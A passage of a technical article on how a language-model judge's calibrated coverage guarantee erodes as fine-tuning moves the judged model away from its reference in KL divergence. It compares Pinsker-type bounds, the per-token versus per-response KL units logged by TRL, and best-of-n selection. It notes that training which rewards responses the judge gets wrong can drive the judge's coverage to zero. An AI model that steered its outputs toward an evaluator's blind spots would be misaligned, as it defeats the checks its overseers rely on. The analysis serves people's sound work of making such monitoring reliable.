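Guaranteed coverage falls fastest at very small divergences, because Pinsker's bound grows with the square root of K. The first hundredth of a nat lowers coverage by 7 points, while going from 0.99 to 1 nat lowers it by about a third of a point.

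Best-of-n sampling shows how small these divergences are. Its K is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula that Gao and colleagues use. Drawing two responses and keeping the better one gives at most 0.19 nats. For a judge calibrated to 90 percent on single draws, that lowers the guarantee to 59 percent, and by n = 14 it falls to zero.

The same thresholds apply if the judge causes the shift, for example by supplying the reward in training. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves the transfer inequality for data whose distribution depends on the predictor in use, with the loss again at most V.

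### How little the model may move

A developer can also calculate the largest K that keeps the loss of coverage within an acceptable amount d. By Pinsker's inequality, K can be up to 2d². For a selective judge with acceptance rate c, the error rate among accepted cases rises by at most V/c, so K can be up to 2(dc)² if the acceptable rise is d.

| Tolerated loss | Conformal set | Selective judge, c = 0.8 | Selective judge, c = 0.5 |
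|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0002 nats | 0.00013 nats | 0.00005 nats |
| 5 points | 0.005 | 0.0032 | 0.00125 |
| 10 points | 0.02 | 0.0128 | 0.005 |
| 20 points | 0.08 | 0.051 | 0.02 |
| 50 points | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.125 |

For small losses, Bretagnolle–Huber allows only about half as much KL divergence as Pinsker, so it is the wrong inequality to use here, even though it is never vacuous.

The film-review model's KL divergence of 6.76 nats is 338 times the 0.02 nats at which the loss is guaranteed to be at most 10 points. Recalibrating during training would help, but if √K adds across successive stages, as Gao and colleagues assume, the run would need 19 stages to keep each one within 0.02 nats. The developer would have to collect 18 new sets of human labels. Someone who only needs to judge the finished model would do better to collect one new set on its outputs.

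### Why escalating more cases makes the guarantee more fragile

A selective judge's guarantee reaches zero when V = (1 − α)c. With Pinsker's inequality, this happens at

K = 2((1 − α)c)².

With α = 0.2 and c = 0.8, close to the setting in which Jung and colleagues met their 80 percent target, Pinsker's bound stops guaranteeing anything at about 0.82 nats. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.5, close to what Badshah and colleagues report for their larger judges on MT-Bench, it stops at about 0.41 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stops sooner in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.23 nats.

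At 0.01 nats, the guaranteed agreement rate is 71 percent for the first judge and 76 percent for the second. The second judge's guarantee falls faster, and at 0.1 nats it is 45 percent, compared with 52 percent for the first.

The fewer cases a judge accepts, the weaker the guarantee on its error rate among them, because the inequality has to allow for every change falling among those cases. Suppose V is 0.1, so that fine-tuning can turn at most 100 of every 1,000 cases from right to wrong. A judge that accepts 800 cases with a 20 percent error rate starts with 160 errors and could end with 260, or 32.5 percent of the cases it accepts. A judge that accepts 250 with a 10 percent error rate starts with 25 errors and could end with 125, or half.

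*COFT* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If two distributions are a distance V apart, then after conditioning both on the same set of outcomes, the distance between them is at most V divided by the smaller of the set's two probabilities. For a judge, the set is the cases it accepts. The earlier argument for selective judges gives a slightly tighter bound, because it divides by the larger of the two acceptance rates.

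Because Pinsker's bound depends on the square root of K, halving the acceptance rate cuts the permitted divergence to a quarter. For a conformal set, a stricter α raises the permitted divergence. For a selective judge, it also makes the judge accept fewer cases, which can lower the permitted divergence by much more. The table below applies the formula to the acceptance rates that Badshah and colleagues measured on MT-Bench, as if those responses had come from π0.

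| α | Llama-3.1-70B accepts | Guarantee gone by | Qwen2.5-7B accepts | Guarantee gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.2% | 0.009 nats | 1.8% | 0.0006 nats |
| 0.10 | 54.3% | 0.48 | 24.6% | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 79.0% | 0.90 | 55.6% | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 95.0% | 1.16 | 80.2% | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 1.13 | 99.1% | 1.10 |

Lowering α from 0.20 to 0.05 makes the Llama judge's guarantee more than 100 times as sensitive to divergence. A developer who expects the judged model to change may therefore get a more durable guarantee by choosing a higher α.

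Escalation still limits total errors, because a judge that accepts only a quarter of cases can't be wrong on more than a quarter of all cases, however the model changes. The guarantee about the verdicts the judge does return becomes less reliable. If the tuned model's outputs raise the acceptance rate, the cap on total errors rises too, so the developer should keep measuring that rate.

These thresholds assume that only one response in each pair comes from the tuned model. If the judge compares two independent responses from the tuned model, as it might when building training data, their KL divergences add up to 2K. This halves every threshold for K, from 0.82 to 0.41 nats in the first example and from 0.41 to 0.20 nats in the second.

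The guaranteed agreement falls to 50 percent, the level of a coin flip, well before it reaches zero. With one tuned response per pair, it falls to 50 percent at a KL divergence of 0.115 nats for α = 0.2 and c = 0.8, and at 0.08 nats for α = 0.1 and c = 0.5. With two tuned responses per pair, it does so at 0.058 and 0.04 nats, respectively.

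## Why do long responses make the guarantee worse?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and fine-tuning can change the probabilities at every token. K adds up these changes, so with the same change per token, it is larger for long responses than for short ones. If the tuned model differs from π0 by 0.01 nats per token on average, a judge calibrated to 90 percent coverage has no guarantee once responses reach about 166 tokens, or a little over a hundred English words.

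### Adding up the tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens written so far (the prefix). The logarithm of π(y)/π0(y) is therefore a sum of log-ratios, one per token. For a given prefix, the average log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, or the per-token KL. Averaging over responses gives the chain rule:

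K = average over responses y from π of the sum of the per-token KLs along y.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it in a few lines in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The prefixes must come from the first of the two distributions being compared, which here is π.

Suppose every response starts with "Sure" or "Sorry". π0 picks each word half the time, while π picks "Sure" 80 percent of the time, so the first token contributes 0.19 nats to K. If the rest of the response contributes 0.1 nats after "Sure" and 0.5 after "Sorry", then K = 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.37 nats. Weighting the two openings by π0's probabilities instead of π's would wrongly give 0.49.

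Under the chain rule, each change adds to K once, at the token where it happens. If one model says "Sure" more often, the text that follows also changes, but later tokens add to K only if the two models would continue the same prefix differently.

Responses vary in length, so Amini and colleagues treat the end of a response as one more token. Neither model writes anything after it, so the remaining terms are zero. Text that the model didn't write, such as a search result or a user's reply, also adds nothing to the KL divergence if its source responds to a given transcript in the same way whichever model produced it, because the text's probability then cancels out of π/π0. For a judge that assesses a whole conversation, the relevant length is the number of tokens the model wrote across all its turns.

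### How long a response can be

If the per-token KL averages k over T tokens, the total KL, K, is kT. Dividing the thresholds from the previous section by k gives the response lengths in the table, in tokens. The selective judge has α = 0.2 and c = 0.8, and only one response per comparison comes from the tuned model.

| Mean per-token KL | K at 500 tokens | K at 4,096 tokens | Conformal set (α = 0.1) loses 10 points by | Conformal set reaches zero at | Selective judge reaches zero at |
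|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 5 nats | 41 nats | 2 tokens | 166 tokens | 82 tokens |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 20 | 1,660 | 819 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 200 | 16,600 | 8,190 |

The conformal judge keeps any guarantee on 32,000-token responses only if the mean per-token KL is below about 0.00005 nats. Calibrating to 99 percent instead of 90 percent helps only a little. At 0.01 nats per token, it extends the guarantee from 166 tokens to 392.

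The table assumes the mean is the same at every length, but real shifts are uneven across positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They ran the base model and each trained version over that version's own solutions to competition math problems and measured how far the next-token distributions differed at each position. The difference was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98 percent for the more tightly constrained SimpleRL version. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model shifted far more positions.

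The shifts were largest on average near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. A mean measured on long responses can therefore be far too low for short ones. Suppose K grows by 1 nat over the first 50 tokens and by 0.0001 nats per token after that. Over 4,096 tokens, the mean is 0.00034 nats per token. Multiplying this by 500 gives a K of 0.17 nats for a 500-token response, but the true figure is 1.05.

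### The mistake of using a per-token figure as K

The judge evaluates the whole response, so K is the total divergence over all its tokens. At a mean of 0.01 nats per token, K is 5 nats for a 500-token response, and a judge calibrated to 90 percent has a guaranteed coverage of zero. A developer who mistakes the per-token mean for K gets V ≤ 0.07 from Pinsker's inequality, which suggests coverage of at least 83 percent. But that 0.07 only limits how much the probability of an event at a single position, such as the next token being "not", can change on average.

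*Sparse but Critical* shows how much a few tokens can matter. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's solutions recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions reduced performance to the base level. The two models agreed at most positions but differed greatly in how often they solved problems.

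Logs don't always make clear whether KL is measured per token or per response. For example, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, an open-source training library, describes one logged value only as the mean KL divergence between the current and reference policies. Another logged value, the "non-score reward", is essentially β times the sum of the per-token KLs over the response. The developer can divide its absolute value by β to get a per-response figure, then compare that with the logged KL to see which unit it uses.

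Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* defines the KL estimate for a single token, then describes the logged value as an average over the generated completions. This value is probably a per-token average, though a reader could easily mistake it for a per-response figure. TRL logs the mean completion length separately, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of K. The length correctly excludes tokens returned by tools. By default, β is zero and TRL logs no KL.

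Multiplying the mean KL per token by the mean response length gives K only if the code pooled all tokens before averaging. Suppose half the responses have 100 tokens at 0.001 nats each and half have 1,900 tokens at 0.01. Their totals are 0.1 and 19 nats, so K is 9.55. The pooled mean is 0.00955 nats, and multiplying it by the mean length of 1,000 gives 9.55. If the code instead averages within each response and then across responses, it logs 0.0055, and multiplying by 1,000 gives only 5.5 nats. Summing the per-token values within each response and then averaging the totals avoids this error.

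### Add first, then take the square root

One valid way to bound V for the whole response is to add up the per-token KLs and apply Pinsker's inequality once. For 4,096 tokens at 0.0001 nats each, the total K is 0.41 nats and V is at most 0.45.

The other is to apply Pinsker's inequality to each token and add up the resulting distances. This relies on a lemma proved in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), that V is at most the expected sum of the per-token total variation distances. The lemma holds because we can turn π0 into π by replacing its next-token distributions one position at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most the average distance at that position, so together they change it by at most the sum. With the same numbers, each token contributes up to 0.00707 and the total is 29, which is useless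 as a bound because V can't exceed 1.

Adding the KL divergences before taking the square root gives √(Tk/2), while taking the square roots first and then adding gives T√(k/2). The second result is larger by a factor of √T, which is 64 here.

The second calculation ignores random variation, as an example with coins shows. A coin that lands heads 50.7 percent of the time differs from a fair coin by about 0.0001 nats of KL and 0.007 of total variation distance per toss. Over 4,096 tosses, it gives about 29 extra heads on average, the same 29 as above. But the number of heads has a standard deviation of 32, so random variation often hides the extra heads, and the total variation distance between the two records of tosses is only about 0.35. Summing the KLs accounts for this variation and gives a bound of 0.45, which is fairly close.

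If the developer knows only the KLs, adding them before taking the square root never gives a worse bound than adding afterward, because √a + √b is always at least √(a + b). This holds however unevenly the shifts are spread over the response.

Adding the distances at each position can give a better bound if the developer has measured them directly. Li and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the change at a position is concentrated on a few tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the distance at that position is 0.0099. The KL is 0.036 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.13, more than thirteen times the actual distance.

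Suppose every response contains ten such positions and the models agree everywhere else. Adding the distances gives V ≤ 0.10, so a judge calibrated to 90 percent is still guaranteed 80 percent. Adding the KLs gives 0.36 nats and V ≤ 0.43, which lowers the guarantee to 47 percent. The distances must be computed over the full vocabulary, or at least not be underestimated. To save memory, Qi and colleagues approximate them using only the sampled token or the 20 most probable tokens. These approximations work well in training, but they are lower bounds on the true distance, so they can't support a guarantee.

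### The same problem in training theory

Reinforcement learning researchers have met this length problem in a different setting. The optimiser often learns from responses written by a slightly older copy of the model, as in the asynchronous runs described earlier. That copy can also differ from the one being trained because the generation software may round numbers differently from the training software. The optimiser uses these responses to estimate how much an update will raise the average reward. Trust-region theory bounds the error in this estimate when the two copies are close.

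If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and no token's KL exceeds δ in any context, the classical bound on the error for a response of T tokens is T(T − 1)δ. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677. They call this bound vacuous because no update can change the average reward by more than 1.

For each token, the classical bound includes a term for drift in the earlier text, estimated as the number of earlier tokens times the largest per-token distance. Adding these terms over all T tokens gives the factor of T². Li and colleagues tighten this bound in several ways. The values below are for 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001.

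| How the bound treats drift in the earlier text | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Adds per-token distances (classical) | 1,677 |
| Adds per-token distances but caps each total at 1 | 113.8 |
| Adds KLs, then applies Pinsker's inequality | 35.0 |
| Applies Pinsker's inequality to a whole-response KL of 0.01 nats | 8.2 |
| Uses directly measured distances | 4.1 |

The two lowest bounds, 8.2 and 4.1, depend on further assumptions. The 8.2 assumes a KL of 0.01 nats for the whole response. At the maximum per-token shift, 4,096 tokens would produce 0.41 nats, and the same formula would give 52. The 4.1 assumes a distance of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole response. Even the lowest bound in this example is about four times the maximum reward, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. The bound of 35.0 would fall below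 1 only if no token's KL exceeded about 0.000003 nats.

Their training method discards any response on which the two copies differ too much. In one version that trained stably, the cutoff was an average of 0.001 nats per token. If every 4,096-token response were at this cutoff, K would be 4.1 nats, and a judge calibrated to 90 percent on one copy would have no guarantee on the other.

Qi and colleagues also derive a bound that grows in proportion to T rather than T², using the fact that no total variation distance can exceed 1, however much text remains. The bound is four times the maximum reward times the expected sum of the token-level distances over the response, though they call this sum the average token-level distance. With the numbers above, the sum is at most 29 and the bound is 116.

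A follow-up paper, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), sets stricter limits on shifts at early tokens, because a shift there affects the rest of the response. It also limits the average shift up to each point. If the limit on the average is half the per-token limit, the bound halves, but it still grows with T(T − 1).

These results all bound the error in a training estimate, not a judge's coverage. They apply when two policies are close, often only a few updates apart, while a judge may have to handle the effect of an entire fine-tuning run. The figure of 1,677 therefore doesn't show how badly a judge might do. Training error also grows faster with length because it adds up an error for every token. A judge is right or wrong once per response, so Pinsker's bound on its loss of coverage grows only with √T. Early tokens have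 no extra weight in that bound, because a nat adds the same amount to K wherever it occurs.

### Two responses at once, and responses that grow

When a pairwise judge compares two independent responses from the tuned model, the KL doubles, because by the chain rule the pair has the same KL as one response of twice the length. For the selective judge in the table above, the guarantee at 0.01 nats per token then ends at 41 tokens per response instead of 82. At 0.0001 nats per token, it ends at 4,096 tokens per response.

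Fine-tuning can also make responses longer. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so it penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Hugging Face describes this as a length bias and offers a version that divides by a constant instead. Suppose the mean length rises from 500 to 2,000 tokens during training while the per-token KL stays at 0.001 nats. K rises from 0.5 to 2 nats, and the guarantee for a judge calibrated to 90 percent falls from 40 percent to zero. A developer who tracked only per-token KL would not see this change. To convert per-token KL to K, the developer must use the tuned model's response length, because K averages over the tuned model's responses.

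A change in length adds to K even if nothing else changes. Suppose π0 has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping after each token, fine-tuning lowers this to 1 in 2,000, and the two models otherwise choose words with the same probabilities. The per-token KL is only 0.0008 nats, but it adds up to 1.6 nats over an average of 2,000 tokens. At that KL, a judge calibrated to 90 percent has a guarantee of less than 1 percent.

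## Would a sharper inequality rescue the guarantee?

Sharper inequalities exist, but they help little. For a judge calibrated to 90 percent coverage, the best one raises the KL divergence at which the guarantee reaches zero from 1.66 to 2.30 nats. No inequality that uses only K and α can raise it further, and the GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews is at 6.76 nats.

### The best possible bound on V

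Igor Vajda published a stronger relative of Pinsker's inequality in 1970, according to the history of such bounds in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009):

K ≥ ln( (1 + V)/(1 − V) ) − 2V/(1 + V).

To use it, a developer must solve numerically for the V at which the right-hand side equals K, and Canonne finds the inequality much more cumbersome than Bretagnolle–Huber for that reason. At V = 0.9 the right-hand side is 2.944 − 0.947, or 2.00 nats, so the 90 percent judge keeps some guarantee up to that divergence. Below about 1.2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter upper bound on V.

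Vajda also asked for the best possible inequality of this kind, which would give the smallest K that any two distributions a distance V apart can have. To find it, it is enough to consider pairs of distributions with only two outcomes. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, shows this using the first step of the proof of Pinsker's inequality. Recording only whether the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions happened leaves V the same and can't raise K, so every pair has a two-outcome counterpart with the same V and no larger K.

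If the event has probability p under π and p − V under π0, only p remains to be chosen. The smallest K for a given V is the minimum over p of

p ln( p/(p − V) ) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p + V) ).

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, derive an equivalent explicit formula. They also quote an earlier solution by Fedotov and colleagues, which traces the whole curve as a number t runs from 0 upwards. With V on the scale from 0 to 1, it is

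V = (t/2) × ( 1 − (coth t − 1/t)² )

K = ln(t/sinh t) + t coth t − t²/sinh² t.

At t = 1.75, for example, K is 1.00 nat and V is 0.664. The total variation distance between two policies 1 nat apart is therefore at most 0.664, compared with the bound of 0.707 from Pinsker's inequality.

At larger divergences, the bounds are easier to compare by the overlap, 1 − V, the probability that the two policies have in common. Suppose π always does something that π0 does with probability e^(−K). The divergence is then exactly K and the overlap is e^(−K). At large K, no pair of distributions with divergence K has noticeably less overlap. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees an overlap of only about 0.5e^(−K), and Vajda's guarantees 0.74e^(−K).

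Two other refinements fall in the same range. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) raises the factor ½ in Tsybakov's form to e^(−1/e), or about 0.69. Gustavo Gilardoni improved Vajda's inequality to K ≥ −ln(1 − V) − (1 − V) ln(1 + V), which has the best possible factor at large K.

| Bound on V | Guaranteed overlap at large K | 90 percent judge loses its guarantee at |
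|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | none | 1.62 nats |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 0.5e^(−K) | 1.66 |
| Gerchinovitz and colleagues | 0.69e^(−K) | 1.93 |
| Vajda | 0.74e^(−K) | 2.00 |
| Gilardoni | e^(−K) | 2.24 |
| Best possible | e^(−K) | 2.30 |

Bretagnolle–Huber is within a factor of two of the best possible bound. Each extra nat of KL divergence divides the guaranteed overlap by e, so a factor of two corresponds to only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

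### Bounding the judge's failures directly

V limits the change in every event at once, but the developer cares about one event, that the judge's set misses the human's verdict. Its probability is at most α under π0. Call its probability under π the new failure rate, b. If we record only whether the judge failed, the data-processing inequality gives

kl(b‖α) = b ln(b/α) + (1 − b) ln( (1 − b)/(1 − α) ) ≤ K.

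The largest b that satisfies this is the worst failure rate the tuned model can cause, and the guaranteed coverage is 1 − b. For α = 0.1:

- a failure rate of 0.2 needs at least 0.044 nats
- a failure rate of 0.5 needs 0.51 nats
- a failure rate of 1 needs ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

This gives a tighter bound than going through V because raising a rare event's probability by a given amount takes more divergence. Raising a probability from 0.45 to 0.55 takes only 0.020 nats. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 takes more than twice as much, but a bound on V has to allow for the change that needs the smaller divergence.

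The table compares the guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1.

| K (nats) | Better of Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible bound on V | Direct bound on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 50% |
| 1 | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| 2 | none | 3% | 5% |
| 2.31 and above | none | none | none |

The direct bound is the one to use, since it needs only K and α. Its advantage over Pinsker's inequality grows from about 10 percentage points at 0.5 nats to about 13 at 1.62 nats, where Pinsker's guarantee reaches zero. It has almost no advantage over the best bound on V by the time their guarantees reach zero, at 2.302 and 2.303 nats.

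Conformal prediction already has a version of this bound. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) study the worst coverage a conformal method can have when new data come from any distribution within a fixed divergence of the calibration data. They reduce the problem to comparing two yes-or-no distributions and solve it by binary search.

The bound also holds after averaging over random calibration samples, because kl is jointly convex and so the divergence between two average failure rates is never more than the average divergence. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the same inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. A developer could therefore apply it to a graded error, such as the gap between the judge's and the human's scores as a fraction of the scale.

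For a formula that needs no search, they give a short proof of a refinement of Pinsker's inequality by Ordentlich and Weinberger:

b ≤ α + √(K/φ), where φ = ln( (1 − α)/α ) / (1 − 2α).

Pinsker's inequality has 2 where this formula has φ, which is 2.75 at α = 0.1 and 4.69 at α = 0.01. With α = 0.1 and K = 0.1 nats, the formula guarantees 71 percent coverage, about halfway between the 68 percent from Pinsker's inequality and the 74 percent from the exact calculation.

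A selective judge needs a slightly different calculation. Its guarantee ends when the shift can remove every case that the judge accepts and gets right, which make up (1 − α)c of all cases under π0. The cheapest way to remove them is to leave the relative probabilities of all other cases alone, and this takes

K = −ln( 1 − (1 − α)c ).

With α = 0.2 and c = 0.8, that is 1.02 nats, compared with 0.82 from Pinsker's inequality. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it is 0.60 instead of 0.41. Escalating more cases still makes the guarantee more fragile.

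### Why nothing beats ln(1/α)

Gerchinovitz and colleagues note that the best bound on b obtainable from kl(b‖α) ≤ K becomes 1 once K reaches ln(1/α). A simple example shows that an argument which doesn't reduce each response to a hit or a miss can't do better.

Suppose that for every prompt, the judge fails on a fixed set of responses with total probability α under π0. Let π be π0 conditioned on the judge failing. We can sample from π by drawing responses from π0 until the judge gets one wrong, and keeping that one. Coverage under π is zero because the judge fails on every response π can produce. Conditioning makes each response in the failing set 1/α times as likely and gives every other response probability zero. Therefore ln(π/π0) = ln(1/α) for every response π can produce, so K = ln(1/α).

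A developer who knows only that α = 0.1 and K = 2.30 can't exclude this case, so no valid inequality can guarantee any coverage there. The same construction works at smaller divergences. If the failing responses get a total probability of b and the rest get 1 − b, with the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, the divergence is exactly kl(b‖α). For example, raising the failure rate from 0.1 to one half makes the failing responses five times as likely and the others five-ninths as likely, which gives a divergence of 0.51 nats. The direct bound is therefore exact at every K, and no valid inequality that uses only α and K can improve the entries in its column of the table above.

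KL-penalised training would produce these policies if the reward were 1 for responses the judge gets wrong and 0 for all others. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recall in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence is proportional to π0(y) × e^(r(y)/β). With this reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of a failure by e^(1/β) and changes nothing else. At β = 0.455, it turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, as in the example just given.

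The same cutoff appears in robust reinforcement learning, where an agent plans for the worst environment within a KL divergence δ of the one it has sampled. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem changes qualitatively once δ reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest nonzero probability of any transition between states. An adversary allowed that much divergence can make the worst possible next state certain, so the agent must plan for the worst path, however unlikely that path originally was.

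### What a stricter α can buy

The guarantee holds until K = ln(1/α), so a developer can extend it by calibrating to a smaller α. This threshold exceeds the Bretagnolle–Huber threshold by exactly ln(2 − α), which is at most 0.69 nats. At 6.76 nats, any guarantee requires α below 0.00116, instead of 0.00058 under Bretagnolle–Huber, and the minimum number of human labels falls from 1,724 to 862. At 10 nats, α must be below 0.000045, which takes about 22,000 labels instead of 44,000.

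Those labels only buy coverage above zero. Bounds on V put a ceiling on what more labels can achieve, because they subtract the same V however small α is. The direct bound has no such ceiling. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give the approximation

b ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/α),

which falls towards zero as α shrinks. But it falls very slowly. Guaranteeing 50 percent coverage at 6.76 nats takes an α of about 0.0000003, or three million labelled cases. At 10 nats it takes 1.9 billion.

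Cauchois and colleagues designed their method for this kind of adjustment. The user states how large a shift to prepare for, and the method calibrates to a stricter level so that coverage still meets the target after the shift. The table shows what a user would need for 90 percent coverage on the tuned model's responses.

| Shift to withstand | α on the reference policy | Minimum human labels |
|---|---|---|
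| 0.1 nats | 0.017 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.00026 | about 3,800 |
| 1 | 0.0000018 | about 570,000 |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 10⁴⁵ |

For a shift of 0.1 nats this is practical, and probably cheaper than collecting new labels after every small update. It is no longer practical at 1 nat, where the intervals would have to be wide enough to miss fewer than two human scores in a million. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would usually mean reporting the whole scale.

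### Best-of-n, where the worst case is known

Best-of-n sampling shows how much it matters to know only K and α. The developer knows exactly how π is produced from π0 and can therefore calculate K, V and the worst coverage and compare them with the bounds.

Assume the reward model's score is continuous and no two responses tie. Let u be the share of π0's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw from π0, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The likelihood ratio π/π0 for a response at rank u is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

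K is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n draws, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For V, find the rank above which best-of-n makes responses more common. The ratio exceeds 1 when u is above u* = n^(−1/(n−1)). Responses above u* have probability 1 − u* under π0 and 1 − (u*)ⁿ under best-of-n, so

V = u* − (u*)ⁿ.

With n = 4, u* is 0.63 and V is 0.63 − 0.16 = 0.47. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same expression.

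The coverage guarantee needs neither formula. If the judge would succeed on all n draws, it succeeds on whichever one the reward model picks. When the judge fails on a fraction α of π0's responses to each prompt, this has probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so

coverage under best-of-n ≥ (1 − α)ⁿ.

If the failure rate varies between prompts but averages α, the bound still holds, because the average of (1 − failure rate)ⁿ is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. It also holds for any selection rule, with or without ties. Coverage falls to (1 − α)ⁿ when the judge fails on exactly the top-scored fraction α of responses, because one failing draw among the n is then enough to ensure that a failing response is selected.

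The table gives these quantities for α = 0.1. The last five columns are guaranteed coverage.

| n | K (nats) | V | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Direct bound from K | From the exact V | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 59% | 48% | 67% | 65% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 34% | 21% | 45% | 43% | 66% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.78 | none | none | 8% | 12% | 19% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.92 | none | none | none | none | 0.1% |

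At n = 4 the true worst case is 66 percent, nearly twice what Pinsker's inequality guarantees. Even the direct bound, the best possible using K alone, gives only 45 percent, because it has to allow for a policy whose entire 0.64 nats come from making the judge fail more often. Under best-of-4, the failure rate can rise only from 10 to 34 percent, which accounts for 0.22 nats. The other 0.42 come from favouring higher-scored responses within the failing group and within the rest.

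Knowing how the responses were selected can recover this difference, but a better inequality can't. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats. To guarantee 50 percent coverage there, a developer who knows that the shift came from best-of-n needs an α of about 0.0000116, or some 87,000 labels, compared with 1.9 billion from K alone. With the usual α of 0.1, the exact worst case at n = 60,000 is below 10⁻²⁷⁴⁵, so the developer has practically no guarantee even if they know the selection method.

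### When the formula overstates K

Language models produce discrete text, so a continuous score is only an approximation. Many papers nevertheless treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, and Mroueh extended the proof to reward models that give different responses the same score.

The formula can give a value much larger than K. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model prefers one of them. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives the preferred output, so K approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. Similarly, if the highest-scored response has probability 1 percent under π0, K levels off at ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however many samples the developer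 draws.

The formula is usually close for long free-form responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 64, that is below 0.01 nats if every response has a probability under about one in a million. A paragraph sampled at temperature 1 will normally meet this condition, but a one-word answer won't.

Overstating K leaves the guarantee valid but weaker than necessary. Beirami and colleagues also propose a closer estimate, which uses the probability π0 assigned to the selected response. They conjecture, without proof, that its average never falls below the true K, and the results of tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests are consistent with this. Until someone proves it, a developer who needs a guarantee should use the formula, or skip K and use (1 − α)ⁿ.

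### How close selection comes to the worst case

The worst case for best-of-n occurs only when the reward model ranks the judge's failures highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a milder version, in which correct and incorrect answers have separate distributions of reward scores. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls as n grows, because the highest scores increasingly belong to incorrect answers.

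For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 point and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the means differ by 1.5 points instead, n* is about 90. For a judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model, coverage would similarly hold steady or rise at small n and then decline. In the worst-case formula, coverage falls from the second draw onwards.

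## Do judges really fail at these divergences?

Some judges keep their accuracy on models so different that no bound guarantees anything, while others fail almost completely. So we can't predict from a vacuous bound whether a judge will fail. Much depends on whether training rewarded the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes, which K doesn't measure.

The bounds could be too pessimistic because the two policies are closer together than K guarantees, or because they are far apart in ways that don't affect the judge.

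### Measuring the distance directly

A developer who can estimate K can also estimate V without using an inequality. Draw a response y from π and compute its log-ratio L = ln(π(y)/π0(y)), as for K. Then

V = average over responses y from π of max(0, 1 − π0(y)/π(y)),

where the quantity inside the average equals max(0, 1 − e^(−L)). This is B from the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which averaged 0.3 in the example with three possible responses.

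Every response contributes between 0 and 1, which limits the sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true V exceeds an estimate from 512 responses to independently drawn prompts by more than 0.054 at most 5 percent of the time. With 10,000 responses, the margin is 0.012. The reviews that π0 writes often and π almost never writes made K3 unreliable in the film-review test, but they contribute 0 here. Very large log-ratios don't make the estimate unstable either, because a response at 3 nats already contributes 0.95 and none can contribute more than 1.

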